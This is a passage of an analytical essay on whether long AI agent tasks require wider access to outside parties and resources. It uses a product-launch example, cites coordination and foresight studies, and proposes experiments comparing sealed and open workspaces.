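Many of the long tasks that companies pay for are open-ended. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both advise developers to start with the simplest solution and reserve agents for open-ended tasks. If companies follow that advice, agents will get many tasks whose steps nobody could list in advance. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) starts from the related problem that capable models remain hard to deploy in open institutions.

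Longer tasks also require more information, resources and cooperation in total, even if these needs are no more common in any one week. If each week's worth of human work has a 10 percent chance of requiring something from outside the workspace, an agent can finish a 26-week task in a sealed workspace only 6 percent of the time. This matters when deciding whether to seal the workspace, because a single missing permission can stop the work.

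A deployer can prevent many of these stops. For example, a person can collect the code, documents and passwords before a migration, and then answer questions during the run. In the ten-day machine learning project, the agent could take every problem it couldn't settle to one person, while a human in the same job might have had a dozen contacts.

As agents get faster, this arrangement takes up a larger share of the total time. Suppose the kettle launch requires 400 exchanges with outside parties and a person spends ten minutes passing on each one, or 67 hours in all. That was less than 7 percent of the work when a person did all 1,000 hours, but it is more than the 44 hours the agent needs for everything else. The company would save a good deal of time by letting the agent write to the factory directly. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) raises the similar question of how many agents a human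 expert can supervise reliably without excessive fatigue. Research on human organizations suggests that the answer depends on the goal and the field.

Companies may widen agents' access even when the tasks could succeed without it. But the pressure to do so comes from the number of outside exchanges a task involves, so a long proof, which involves almost none, creates little pressure.

### Dividing the work and keeping people in contact

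The main argument against the inference is that companies can separate the long part of a task from the broad part. One agent can design the kettle's packaging and another can draft the contract, each in a closed workspace, while a person deals with the factory. The launch still takes eleven months and involves many outside parties, but no agent has a long task or many contacts.

Human organizations have to work around limits that AI agents may not share. Imas and colleagues name three: people have finite attention and memory, they can't put everything they know into words, and they have their own careers to look after. Copies of one AI model can pass on their complete working state and pursue the same objective. If part of a human hierarchy exists only to cope with those limits, AI agents won't need that part for longer tasks.

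Agents still coordinate badly. Imas and colleagues cite one study from 2025 in which multi-agent systems failed on 41 to 87 percent of tasks, and another in which adding agents lowered performance on sequential planning by 39 to 70 percent. The Bun translation in 2026 went much better, but it had a million automatic checks to catch mistakes, and a product launch has nothing comparable.

Removing human limits changes only what happens inside the organization. A thousand copies of an agent can't sign a contract for the retailer or make the safety laboratory's decision. Dividing the work differently can change which agent or person deals with these outside parties, but a product launch still needs them. The inference that scope grows with horizon is therefore more plausible for the whole undertaking than for any one agent in it.

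Companies have a good reason to leave some of those dealings to people. Farach cites a benchmark by Pan and colleagues that tests how well AI models choose between ways to continue a piece of work. Their average accuracy was 62.3 percent when the deciding evidence had already appeared, but 21.0 percent when it would come only after substantial further work. In a closed workspace, an agent can often make up for poor foresight by trying several routes and keeping the best, but it can't order several production runs of kettles and cancel the ones that turn out badly.

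However, keeping people in charge of such commitments limits what the agents can do alone. If the factory offers a discount that expires at midnight, an agent without authority to accept it will miss it. Whether losing the discount matters more than the risk of a bad purchase depends on the company, not on how many hours of work the launch takes.

### Observations that would separate the views

A direct experiment would give agents two versions of the same long task. In the sealed version, the researchers would supply everything an experienced person expected the task to need. In the open version, the agents could also contact people and obtain further resources. If long tasks require engagement, the open version's advantage should grow with task length. If they don't, good preparation should keep that advantage small at every length. If each version used a separate set of comparable tasks,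 the researchers would need about 80 tasks per version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in success from 80 to 60 percent.

Company records could show whether the amount of work matters or the time until someone can judge it. Among assignments with similar amounts of human working time, researchers could compare those that someone can judge in a week with those that take a year. If outside events explain the pattern, the year-long assignments should involve more kinds of outside parties. Researchers should then compare assignments that are judged on the same date but require different amounts of work. If engagement with outside parties still rises with the hours of work, the amount of work matters in its own right. The sample would have to include sealed tasks, or the result would show only which tasks companies had chosen to open up.

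Comparing companies would test the role of convention. If two companies give the same agent the same assignment, but only one lets it contact suppliers, the difference in whom it contacts reflects company policy. Their results would show whether the wider access was useful.

Each new model also provides a test. When a faster agent cuts the run time of an assignment from a week to a day, the safety laboratory still takes two months. The number of outside parties the agent deals with should fall if the long run time was the cause, but stay about the same if the cause was the assignment's total calendar time. If the burden of passing on messages widens agents' access, companies should first let agents contact outsiders directly on assignments like the kettle launch, even short ones, while agents working on proofs stay in closed workspaces however long they run.
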